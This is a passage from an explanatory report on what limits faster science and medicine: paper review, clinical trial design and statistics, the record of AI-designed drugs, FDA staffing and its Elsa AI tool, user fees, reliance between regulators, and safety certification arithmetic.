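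Compulsory reviewing is the only one of these measures that adds capacity as submissions grow. ACL Rolling Review gave heavier reviewing loads to authors with several papers, and let those who could not manage them withdraw and resubmit in the next round without a penalty. The policy is fair to reviewers, but it delays good work by people with heavy teaching or caring duties. It can also produce hurried reviews from unwilling reviewers, some of whom will hand the work to AI.

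Penalties for invented references seem easier to justify than a cap, because inventing a reference is clearly wrong. ICLR rejected every paper in which its chairs confirmed one, without sending it through the rest of the process. Its software wrongly flagged many references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so people checked each case and authors could appeal. Those safeguards matter because genuine references vastly outnumber invented ones. Topaz's team had more than 97 million references to check. If software wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 1,000, it would raise about 97,000 false alarms, while even at the early 2026 rate the papers would contain only about 14,000 invented references. A penalty can also fall on honest authors who made Topaz's mistake, and Yin found the problem especially common in small teams and among people early in their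 careers. arXiv's one-year bans for careless AI-written papers would be much harsher on such people than a rejected manuscript. Penalties also may not work for long, because an AI system can look up its own references before anyone submits the paper.

Ma would make authors do more of the work that reviewers do now. Each paper would come with a "blueprint", a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a reviewer could check one link at a time. An AI system could also produce a plausible blueprint, but a false link should be easier to find there than in prose. The extra work would be greatest for researchers whose arguments do not divide neatly into parts.

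### Using a paper that has passed

Acceptance after peer review means that a few people who know the field read the paper, thought it worth publishing and found no flaw they considered fatal. That is a good reason to read the paper, cite it as evidence and spend money on testing its claims. It is not enough to justify treating patients or changing the design of a bridge, because reviewers can accept a paper without seeing its data or repeating the experiment. Users should wait for independent results when a mistake would be hard to undo, as when a hospital changes a dose.

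Rejection is also weak evidence. In the 2021 experiment, the second committee accepted about one in seven of the papers that the first had rejected. Anyone planning to rely on a paper would learn more from knowing what the reviewers examined. The blogger sphelps proposes that journals publish signed reviews beside each article, which would let readers see whether anyone had looked closely at the part that matters to them.

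## Clinical trials as a limit on new treatments

Doctors need stronger evidence than a published paper before they prescribe a new drug. Most of that evidence comes from clinical trials, in which researchers give the treatment to people and record what happens to them. In most trials of whether a drug works, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or the usual treatment, so apart from chance differences, the groups should differ only in their treatment.

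Each of the three phases usually exposes more people than the last, so that a harmful drug reaches as few as possible. AIAIAI.FYI reproduces the FDA's summary, which covers drugs of all kinds:

| Phase | Main question | People | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| II | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
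| III | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplied together, these rates imply that six or seven of every 100 drugs entering trials get through all three phases. Other estimates are higher. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, puts overall success at about 10 per cent and average phase III success at 57.8 per cent, roughly twice the FDA's figure. How AI-designed drugs compare with "the industry average" therefore depends on which average one uses.

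### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that 10 per cent of patients with some disease die within a year on the usual treatment, and that a new drug would cut this to 8 per cent. With 100 patients in each group (or "arm"), one would expect ten deaths and eight. But luck alone often moves such counts by three or more, so the trial could easily miss the benefit. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each arm is:

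*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ is the share of patients who die on the usual treatment, and *p*₂ is the share who die on the drug. The 1.96 sets two-sided significance at 5 per cent, so a trial of a useless drug would wrongly find a difference, in either direction, one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so if the drug works as well as assumed, the trial will detect the effect four times in five. The term in square brackets measures how much chance affects the results.

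If the death rate falls from 10 to 8 per cent, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.0736 = 0.1636. Dividing by 0.02² gives 409, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 3,200 patients per arm. If the rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the same steps give about 430. The better drug prevents two and a half times as many deaths, and its trial needs less than a seventh as many patients.

AI could therefore shrink trials by finding drugs that work much better. Finding more drugs that work no better would increase the total number of patients needed. Ten drugs that each cut deaths from 10 to 8 per cent would need about 64,000 patients in total if each had its own trial.

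Rare outcomes also make trials larger. A trial of a drug that cuts the risk of a bad outcome by a third needs about 290 patients per arm if the risk falls from 30 to 20 per cent, but about 3,800 if it falls from 3 to 2 per cent. Trials of drugs for osteoporosis, which weakens bones, must be large because fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk. According to Teslo, the phase III trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

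Osteoporosis researchers have an unusually good way to pick drug candidates. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and they respond to drugs in a similar way. Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7 per cent of the time, but only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Teslo blames the cost of the trials. Cheap generic drugs have probably put investors off too, but the case still suggests that having good candidates is not enough to get them tested.

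### Where the years go

AI cannot shorten the time a trial has to follow each patient, although it might help researchers find an earlier measurement that predicts the result.

Recruitment is easier to speed up than follow-up. Suppose 100 hospitals each enrol two patients a month, and each patient is followed for a year. A trial that needs 6,400 patients takes 32 months to fill and 44 months in all. One that needs 860 fills in just over four months and finishes in about 16. If AI doubled the rate of enrolment by searching medical records for suitable patients, the large trial would take 28 months and the small one about 14. So AI could save a lot of time on large trials but very little on small ones, where follow-up takes up most of the time.

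Every hospital also has to get ethical approval, agree a contract, train staff and receive the drug before it can enrol anyone. After this preparation, rentosertib's phase II trial enrolled only about three patients per site. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, expects AI to help with statistics and writing submissions to the FDA, but not with negotiations with hundreds or thousands of sites. Teslo thinks AI can already help to choose sites and match patients to trials, though only at the margins. Neither expects quick contracts. AI can draft a contract in minutes, but the hospital and the company still have to agree on it.

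Cost limits how many trials can run at once. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that the three phases of trials for a cancer drug take an average of 10.8 years and cost $670.8 million, including the cost of capital and of failed drugs.

AI has not yet reduced these times across the industry. Roland (2026) writes in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that drug development in 2025 took as long as at any point in the past decade. The gaps between trials got longer, and so did the trials themselves, partly because enrolment was slow.

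The number of drugs in development has not surged either. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that the data firm Citeline thinks the total has probably been fairly flat over the past few years. If AI were sending many more candidates into trials, this count should be rising. But it would not include molecules that a company has designed and cannot afford to develop. In medicine, the backlog may consist mostly of candidates that nobody has paid to test, which are hard to count.

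### How AI-designed drugs have done

Jayatunga and colleagues published an early count of trial results in 2024, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* By the end of 2023, 24 drugs from companies built around AI had finished phase I and 21 of them had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In phase II, the AI companies' rate was about 40 per cent, which Jayatunga and colleagues considered ordinary. The data firm PitchBook puts the industry's current phase II average at 29 per cent, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But only ten of the AI drugs had finished phase II, and with four successes out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent.

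Luck is a less likely explanation for the phase I result, since 21 successes out of 24 would be surprising if the true rate were below two thirds. But the choice of drugs might explain it. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues argue that most AI companies work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that the companies also supplied much of the data.

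The newest large count is by Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract from the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2026 meeting. They found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by 1 December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty had completed phase I and only eight had completed phase II, though completing a phase does not mean passing it. Eight is fewer than the ten counted two years earlier, so the two teams must have defined an AI drug differently.

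In more recent data from Roland, 75 per cent of small biotechnology companies' AI-enabled drugs succeeded in phase I over the latest three years. That is well above the range Jayatunga and colleagues used for comparison, but only slightly above the FDA's 70 per cent. In phase II, AI-enabled drugs did about as well as similar companies' other drugs, and too few had finished phase III for a comparison.

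This pattern likely arises because phase I mostly tests the molecule, while phase II tests the idea about the disease, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues. AI has become good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates, but the idea about the disease can still be wrong. For example, BenevolentAI's software proposed the target for BEN-2293, an eczema ointment. In a 28-day trial of 91 adults, the drug met its safety goal but did not reduce itching or inflammation enough to meet the trial's goals. AI-designed drugs can also fail on safety. In 2025, the software company Schrödinger stopped work on a cancer drug after the drug caused two deaths in phase I.

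Raising only the phase I pass rate also increases the number of phase II trials needed. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials, 50 per cent pass phase I, 40 per cent of those pass phase II, and 58 per cent of those pass phase III. About 12 drugs succeed, and 50 phase II trials are needed. If the phase I rate alone rises to 85 per cent, about 20 succeed, but 85 phase II trials are needed. Each successful drug still requires slightly more than four phase II trials on average. Raising the phase II rate from 40 to 60 per cent would cut that to about three, so better predictions of which drugs help patients would relieve the bottleneck much more than molecules that are more likely to pass phase I.

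### What rentosertib has shown so far

Rentosertib, the lung drug described earlier, has come further than most. Its phase II trial tested doses of 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day and 60 milligrams once a day.

The 60-milligram group gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), AJMC reports. The placebo group's interval ran from a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6. If the groups are treated as independent, the drug's advantage over placebo was about 119 millilitres, plus or minus roughly 130. The result is promising, but it does not rule out that the drug has no effect on lung capacity. Quality-of-life results were mostly inconclusive, although patients on the highest daily dose reported some improvement in coughing.

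The side effects are more worrying than the headline result suggests. According to IntuitionLabs, only 67 per cent of the 60-milligram group (about 12 of 18 patients) completed treatment, compared with 88 per cent of the placebo group (about 15 of 17). Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and four of those were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the same disease. If a third of patients stop within 12 weeks, a year-long trial could lose many more, which would make its results harder to interpret because patients who stop may differ from those who continue.

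Insilico Medicine's Phase III trial of its AI-developed drug will test whether patients can stay on the drug as well as whether it works. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) calls the year-long, placebo-controlled design "surprisingly traditional". Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told the publication that once AI has produced a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The company announced in September 2026 that the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things went well.

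Drugs with promising phase II results often fail later. The AI company Recursion was developing REC-994 to treat malformed blood vessels in the brain. In a trial, lesions shrank in 50 per cent of patients on the high dose and 28 per cent of those on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 after results that PharmaVoice calls disappointing.

### Smaller and faster trials

A platform trial tests several treatments against a shared control group, and researchers can add or drop treatments while it runs. The best-known example is RECOVERY, which researchers at the University of Oxford started in March 2020 to test treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. By June the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths and that hydroxychloroquine did not. Within 28 days, 22.9 per cent of the 2,104 patients given dexamethasone had died, compared with 25.7 per cent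 of the 4,321 given usual care. By the formula above, a trial with two equal arms would need about 3,700 patients in each to reliably detect a difference this small, so dozens of small, separate trials could all have missed it.

Trials need fewer patients when several drugs share a control group. Testing four drugs in separate trials with 430 patients per arm takes 3,440 people, while a platform trial with one control arm takes 2,150. Hospitals also sign up once and can then test the next drug without starting again. But if patients in the control group happen to do badly, every drug will look better than it is. Patients and doctors in RECOVERY also knew who was getting which drug. This matters little when researchers count deaths, but it would matter a lot if patients were rating their own breathlessness. RECOVERY had thousands of patients already in hospital and an outcome that took only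 28 days to observe, and few diseases allow both.

In an adaptive trial, researchers decide in advance how early results will change the rest of the trial. They might drop a dose that isn't working, or stop early if the drug is clearly better or clearly useless. But each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. Testing a useless drug at the 5 per cent level five times during a trial will produce a "significant" result about 14 per cent of the time, so adaptive trials need stricter thresholds at each look. Trials that stop early because a drug is doing well also tend to overestimate its benefit, and they provide less evidence about side effects that take months to appear.

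A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumour size or bone density, that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Using one can shorten a trial by years, and investors seem to respond to the shorter trials. Teslo reports a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where the FDA accepts short-term surrogates in about 92 per cent of approvals, with solid tumours, where it does so in about half. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money, though the biology of the cancers might explain some of the difference. The study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

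A drug can improve a surrogate measurement and still harm the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because such heartbeats were a warning of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. AI can search old trials for measurements that predict outcomes, but someone still has to show that changing the measurement changes the outcome. For bone density in osteoporosis, getting regulators to accept the evidence took 12 years. Teslo attributes this to scattered data, an opaque process and weak incentives, since any company can use a surrogate that another has paid to validate.

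Simulated patients could reduce the size of trials the most, but they could also weaken the evidence the most. The cautious version keeps a real control group and uses a model, trained on past patients' records, to predict how each person in the trial would do without the drug. Adjusting the results for those predictions reduces the effect of chance differences between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of *r* with actual outcomes, the trial needs about 1 − *r*² times as many patients, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed by a quarter.

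Replacing the whole control group with old patient records saves far more, but then nobody can tell whether patients did better because of the drug or because they were healthier or had better care than the patients in the records. Simulating the patients who take the drug is riskier still, because a model can predict how a new drug will work only as well as people understand the disease. Phase II trials exist because people often don't understand it well enough.

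### Faster first tests in people

US policy has focused on the start of the process. Before a US phase I trial, a company typically needs an ethics board's approval and must also apply to the FDA. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial. Teslo, who wants the United States to copy this system, says Australian sites can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast. That estimate is rough because it comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

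In July 2026 the US health department was promoting a plan called Operation Trialblazer to speed up early drug research. The plan covers several agencies and aims to modernise rules, enrol more patients in trials and make better use of data (Bilodeau, 2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*). As part of it, the FDA launched its Expedited Investigational New Drug pilot on 15 September, which pairs drug companies with research institutions to bring medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). By November the acting FDA commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, was describing significant public interest in the pilot (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*). That interest does not show that the pilot saves time. The FDA normally has only 30 days to object to a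 first trial, so any large time saving would have to come from preparing the application faster.

Competition from China is part of the motive. Bilodeau writes that US trials continue to lose ground to China. Rentosertib is an example of what the United States could lose, since an American with the disease it targets could not join its published phase II trial or its phase III trial, both of which are in China. However, the phase II researchers called for trials in more varied patients from around the world. In 2022 the FDA decided that a trial run only in China was not enough to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug. A company that saves a year by testing only in China may later have to spend that year on another trial.

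### Rules or biology

Teslo's article is a reply to Dario Amodei, who suggested in an interview that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Researchers testing an excellent drug still have to sign up hospitals, recruit patients and wait. On this view, the main constraint is how institutions run and regulate trials, and better drug design will not remove it.

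Amodei's case is stronger than this suggests. In the worked example above, the better drug shortened the trial from 44 months to 16, because proving a larger benefit takes fewer patients. For a disease whose outcome is clear within a few months, a one-year trial of a very effective drug seems feasible. It is much less plausible for osteoporosis or ageing, where follow-up takes years.

Others think the main constraint is biology. Jack Scannell studies the economics of drug research and runs a biotechnology company. In Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, he points out that about 90 per cent of projects fail in people, although they presumably worked well in mice and cells. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, a company that applies AI to trials, told Bilodeau that regulatory speed "does not necessarily equate to scientific success", and that companies often design trials badly. If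 most drugs fail because people misunderstand the disease, faster trials will mainly reveal those failures sooner.

But faster failures are useful. Teslo notes that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells and animals, and that small early trials would supply the human data these systems lack. So even someone who thinks biology is the main problem has a reason to want easier early trials. Robert Nelsen, another investor whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, asks for both more data and regulatory reform.

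The comparison with Australia helps to separate the effects of rules and logistics from those of biology. A drug acts on the body in the same way in Sydney as in Boston, so if it reaches patients sooner in Sydney, the difference must come from rules and logistics. Nobody suggests that it is more likely to work there. Rules and logistics seem to explain much of the cost of trials and the delay in starting them, while biology explains most of the failures and sets the minimum time needed to find out whether a drug works.

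Phase II failures currently seem to limit AI-designed drugs more than delays in starting phase I do. Operation Trialblazer's pilot speeds up entry to phase I, which these drugs already tend to pass, so its immediate effect could be a longer queue for phase II. It would help more in the long run if the extra human data improved the next candidates. Phase III needs different reforms, and there the limits set by biology and regulation are hard to separate. For example, fractures are rare for biological reasons, but regulators decide whether a company must count fractures or may measure bone density instead.

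## Regulatory review of medicines

After a successful phase III trial, a company still has to persuade a regulator such as the FDA to let it sell the drug.

### From application to decision

A company's application describes the drug's chemistry, how the drug is made, and its effects in animals and people. The FDA divides the application among specialists. Toxicologists read the animal studies, chemists check that every batch will be the same, and doctors judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The agency also gets the data on individual patients, and its statisticians rerun the main analyses. They might, for example, count patients who dropped out as treatment failures and check whether the drug still shows a benefit. Inspectors visit factories and some of the hospitals that ran the trials, and at the hospitals they compare patients' records with the company's data. Reviewers can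 point out that a trial was too short or measured the wrong outcome, but they can't correct the flaw because nobody repeats the trial.

According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the agency has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. It then aims to decide on 90 per cent of novel drugs within ten months, or within six if the drug has priority. The median approval that year took 12 months from submission for standard applications and eight for priority ones. These medians include applications for drugs that were not novel. Reviewing a novel drug takes an average of 7,849 staff hours, or nearly four people working for a year.

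The FDA can meet a target by rejecting an application. If reviewers find serious gaps, the agency sends a "complete response letter", which lists what the company must fix before it applies again. About three quarters of the priority applications and about two thirds of the standard ones filed in the 2024 fiscal year won approval at the first attempt. Approval can take years for the rest. Ryoncil, a cell therapy for children with a dangerous complication of transplants, needed three attempts and almost five years. The FDA had the application for about 19 months and the company had it for 39, so faster review would have made only a modest difference.

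### Permission to test and permission to sell

Companies need the FDA's agreement before they test a drug in people and again before they sell it. Reviewers have 30 days to object to a first trial. During that time they look at the animal results, the manufacturing and the trial plan, mainly to make sure that volunteers will not face unreasonable risks. If they don't object, the trial can start.

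A surge of AI-designed candidates would reach this first check years before the second. Trials take so long that a surge in 2027 might not produce many more applications to sell until the mid-2030s, and then only if someone had paid for the trials. Companies also want advice from the start. In the 2025 fiscal year they made about 5,200 requests for meetings with the FDA and filed only 157 new applications to sell a drug, 75 of them for novel products.

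Overload at the FDA's first review of trial plans could be hard to see. A trial can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, so a stretched agency would probably not build up a queue. Its reviewers would read each plan less carefully, or put more trials on hold to gain time. The FDA's annual report would not show the change, because the agency's review targets do not cover these 30-day reviews. The report does cover the FDA's replies to companies that have answered its objections to a trial. The agency replied on time in 89 per cent of those cases, one percentage point short of its target.

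The second check would be easier to expand than the complexity of an application suggests. Reviewing another 75 novel applications a year, at 7,849 hours each, would take about 590,000 hours, or the work of about 280 full-time staff. This estimate excludes training and management, and good reviewers are hard to find. But 280 is only about a fifth of the number of people the FDA's two drug review centres lost in a single year.

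### The FDA at the end of 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that it lost one-fifth of its review staff in 2025 (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). According to RAPS, the centre that reviews most drugs lost 1,093 more people than it gained in the 2025 fiscal year, and the centre for vaccines and other biological products lost 224. The Trump administration had ordered mass layoffs, and many experienced staff took early retirement.

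The FDA has been trying to rebuild its staff. It had about 2,200 open positions in mid-2026, according to PharmaVoice, and still had more than 1,000 in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). New recruits won't immediately make up for the loss of managers with decades of experience. Elizabeth Jungman, a lawyer who used to work at the agency, told PharmaVoice that those managers knew how to handle applications that didn't fit an existing pattern. Their loss probably matters more for an entirely new kind of treatment than for an AI-designed pill, which the FDA can assess like any other pill.

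The agency has no permanent head either. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him in November. On 30 November the health secretary announced that Sara Brenner would take over as acting commissioner from Kyle Diamantas, who is leaving. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts now expect the FDA to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term.

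All this has had little measured effect on reviews of novel drugs. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* summarises an analysis by Endpoints News of the 53 novel drugs approved in 2025. Only two were approved more than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application, and the agency had extended both reviews to assess new data. But the analysis leaves out drugs that the FDA rejected or had not yet decided on.

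The investment bank RBC found more signs of strain in a wider set of decisions, including those on new uses for existing drugs. In the second half of 2025, 78 per cent of approvals came on time, compared with 85 to 90 per cent in the past. In the third quarter, the FDA missed 11 per cent of its deadlines, up from an average of 4 per cent, according to *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* in Becker's Hospital Review.

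The FDA reports that it was meeting eight of its ten review targets for applications received in the 2025 fiscal year, and it partly blames staff losses for the two misses. Neither miss is good evidence of a slowdown, because each was caused by one late decision out of six or seven. The agency's perfect record on standard novel drugs is equally weak evidence against a slowdown, since it had decided only four of 30 applications by the end of the year.

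Advice to companies may have suffered more. In BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), eight leaders of organisations with drugs in trials complained of slower contact and poorer guidance, especially for small companies. By its own figures, the FDA scheduled 83 per cent of one common type of meeting on time, against a target of 90 per cent, and it says its performance on meetings improved on previous years. Both accounts could be true, because the figures record when meetings took place, not how good the advice was.

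Most of these figures stop in 2025, and reviewers may have had to cut corners or leave since then. In mid-2026, Jungman thought approvals were keeping pace but wondered whether staff were sending more rejection letters to buy time. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* reports that the agency sent 19 such letters for 18 novel drugs in 2025. The agency began publishing the letters that September, so outsiders can now judge whether its reasons are good.

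### Elsa and the newer agents

Since mid-2025 FDA staff have had a language model called Elsa to help them read, write and summarise. When it launched Elsa, the FDA said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial plans and shorten scientific evaluations. It can also summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code. By December, according to the FDA, more than 70 per cent of staff had used it. The agency then added AI agents for longer tasks. These help with reviews before approval, checks on finished reviews, inspections and the monitoring of drugs already on sale.

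In May 2026 the FDA connected a new version of Elsa to a platform that combines data from across the agency. Reviewers used to give the tool documents, but it can now search the FDA's own data. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks this could change how information reaches reviewers. It could greatly help a reviewer looking for a similar side effect in an old application. It also makes omissions more serious, because a reviewer can check each statement in a summary against the original but has to read the whole original to find what the summary omitted.

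Elsa has also made more obvious mistakes. In July 2025 CNN reported that FDA employees had complained that it invented studies and misrepresented real ones. The agency's leaders replied that using Elsa was voluntary. Later versions may well be better, but the FDA has not published an error rate that would show this.

Evidence that the tools save time is also thin. When the FDA announced its plans for AI in May 2025, it quoted a reviewer who said that tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. This is one person's account of the tasks that suited AI best, and it may not count the time spent checking the output. The three-year average time needed to review a novel drug rose slightly, from 7,718 hours to 7,849, but Elsa was available for only the last few months of the later period, so the figures neither show a saving nor rule one out. Jodi Scott, another lawyer PharmaVoice interviewed,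 described a different benefit. She said that AI often flags problematic files in inspections more reliably than human auditors do.

The FDA could settle the question by giving the tools to a random half of its review teams for certain tasks, then comparing the two groups' hours and errors. But it is unclear whether anyone has the authority to order such a test. According to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, the agency's AI chief and acting information chief have both left, and outsiders do not know who now leads AI across the agency.

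Even a large cut in reading time would not shorten a review by the same proportion, because reviewers also wait for inspections and for companies to answer questions. The time saved might be more useful for clearing a backlog of applications, since each reviewer could handle more of them.

### How earlier backlogs ended

Regulators have cleared serious backlogs before. In the late 1980s the FDA typically took more than two years to approve a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA agreed to target dates. The fees paid for about 600 more staff. Congress's auditors later found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

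Fees supplied most of the increase in the FDA's funding between 2008 and 2024, according to GAO's *FDA* (2026), and paid for $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion it spent on the prescription drug programme in the 2025 fiscal year. Critics worry that a regulator will be lenient with the companies that finance it. The FDA keeps the application fee whether or not it approves the drug, which reduces that danger. But Congress renews the fee system every five years after talks between the agency and the industry, so companies have a say in how fast the FDA should work.

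Makers of generic drugs, the cheap copies that other companies can sell after a patent expires, paid no such fees until 2012. By October of that year, about 2,900 applications for generics were waiting, along with nearly 1,900 requests to change products already on sale. A new law raised about $300 million a year from generics companies, and the FDA hired almost 1,000 people. The agency had five years to give a first answer on 90 per cent of the backlog and did so more than a year early, even though new applications in one year reached almost twice the number the law's planners had expected. However, the first answer was often a list of faults, so many drugs left the official backlog long before they reached a pharmacy.

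Britain's backlog was in the earlier check, when companies seek permission to run a trial. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had lost staff and European income after Brexit, and by 2023 companies were waiting well beyond the 30 days an answer should have taken. The agency moved staff from other work, recruited more and spent less effort on lower-risk trials. From September 2023 it was again assessing new applications on time. In October it introduced a 14-day route for the lowest-risk trials, which it expected to cover about a fifth of initial applications. Moving staff was quicker than waiting for recruits to learn the job, but it took people away from their old work, and applications to sell generic drugs in Britain were delayed for longer.

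These examples are encouraging for those who fear that AI will swamp medicines regulators, because money, hiring and lighter checks for safer cases all worked, but applications were not doubling every year in any of them. Regulators also have to be able to use the money to hire staff. In the 2025 fiscal year the FDA collected more in fees than it spent and carried $414 million forward, yet it filled only 17 of the 44 posts it had promised to create, because the government had frozen hiring.

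### Decisions just before a deadline

Review deadlines may make drug approvals less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that once the FDA had deadlines, its approvals bunched up in the weeks before them. Among drugs submitted since 1993, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning, compared with drugs approved at other times.

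Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Reviewers may also settle the easy cases early, which would leave riskier drugs for the end even if nobody rushed. But in that case we would expect drugs approved after the deadline to have the most problems, and the study counted those in the comparison group.

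FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study had some dates wrong, and that they found no significant difference when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter's team corrected its data and stood by its conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis, which again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The link seems more likely than not to be real, though its size is unknown. Since 2012 the FDA has started the review clock for novel drugs after the 60-day filing period, which gives reviewers two more months.

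A deadline that causes some wrong approvals can still do more good than harm. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the user-fee laws had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting useful drugs to patients sooner. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety had cost no more than about 56,000 years of life. The estimate of the loss leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, but it is less than half the low estimate of the gain.

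The study matters for an understaffed agency because its deadlines stay the same when reviewers leave. If the remaining staff meet the deadlines by looking less closely, review times will look normal and the harm will appear years later as warnings and withdrawals. The software company similarly avoided a visible queue by reviewing a smaller share of its code.

### Relying on another country's decision

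Companies usually send much the same evidence to regulators in many countries, and those regulators spend thousands of hours reviewing it separately. Under an approach called reliance, one regulator bases its decision on another's assessment. Since January 2024 the MHRA has used approvals from the United States, the European Union, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Singapore in this way, though it can still refuse a medicine they have approved. It aims to decide within 60 days in the simplest cases and 110 in others, compared with 150 for a full review of its own. The FDA and the European Union also accept each other's inspections of many drug factories, which frees their inspectors to visit factories that neither has inspected.

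Small countries save the most, because they could never employ a specialist in every disease. They also benefit from the FDA's work on individual patients' data, which many regulators do not have the staff to repeat.

When regulators rely on each other's decisions, one regulator's mistake can spread to the others. West Germany and Britain both allowed the sale of thalidomide in the 1950s. In 1960 a company applied to sell it in the United States, where a drug could then go on sale automatically unless the FDA acted within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly judged the application incomplete and asked for more evidence. During her review, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. If the FDA had relied on West Germany's decision, it would have allowed the sale.

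Suppose a regulator approves five of every 100 harmful drugs it reviews. A second country that copies its decisions will approve the same five. If the second country did its own, equally good review, it would also approve about five, so its patients would be no safer on average. But if the two countries made their mistakes independently, they would both approve only one in 400 harmful drugs. When one country approved a harmful drug, the other would usually refuse it, which would give doctors in the first country a warning that copying removes.

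In practice the two regulators' mistakes would be correlated, because both read the same trials. They would tend to go wrong on the same drugs, and neither would be likely to spot a rare side effect that the trials were too small to detect. A second full review is therefore worth less than the simple calculation suggests. It is worth most where reviewers have to use judgement, for example over whether a modest benefit justifies a risk to the liver, and least where they would only repeat a calculation. A country short of reviewers could accept the FDA's statistics and still decide for itself whether a drug's benefits justify its risks.

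## Safety certification of machines, materials and chemicals

Certification does roughly the same job for aircraft and power stations as approval does for drugs. A regulator, or somebody acting for it, decides whether a design meets the safety rules before the public may use it. Most of the effort in drug trials goes into finding out whether the drug works. It is easy to see whether an aircraft flies, so its certifiers mostly judge whether failures are rare enough.

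### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

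*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, if 300 airbags all inflate, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 100 would fail. The same arithmetic limits what a drug trial can show about rare side effects. For a machine that runs continuously, *n* is the number of hours it has run.

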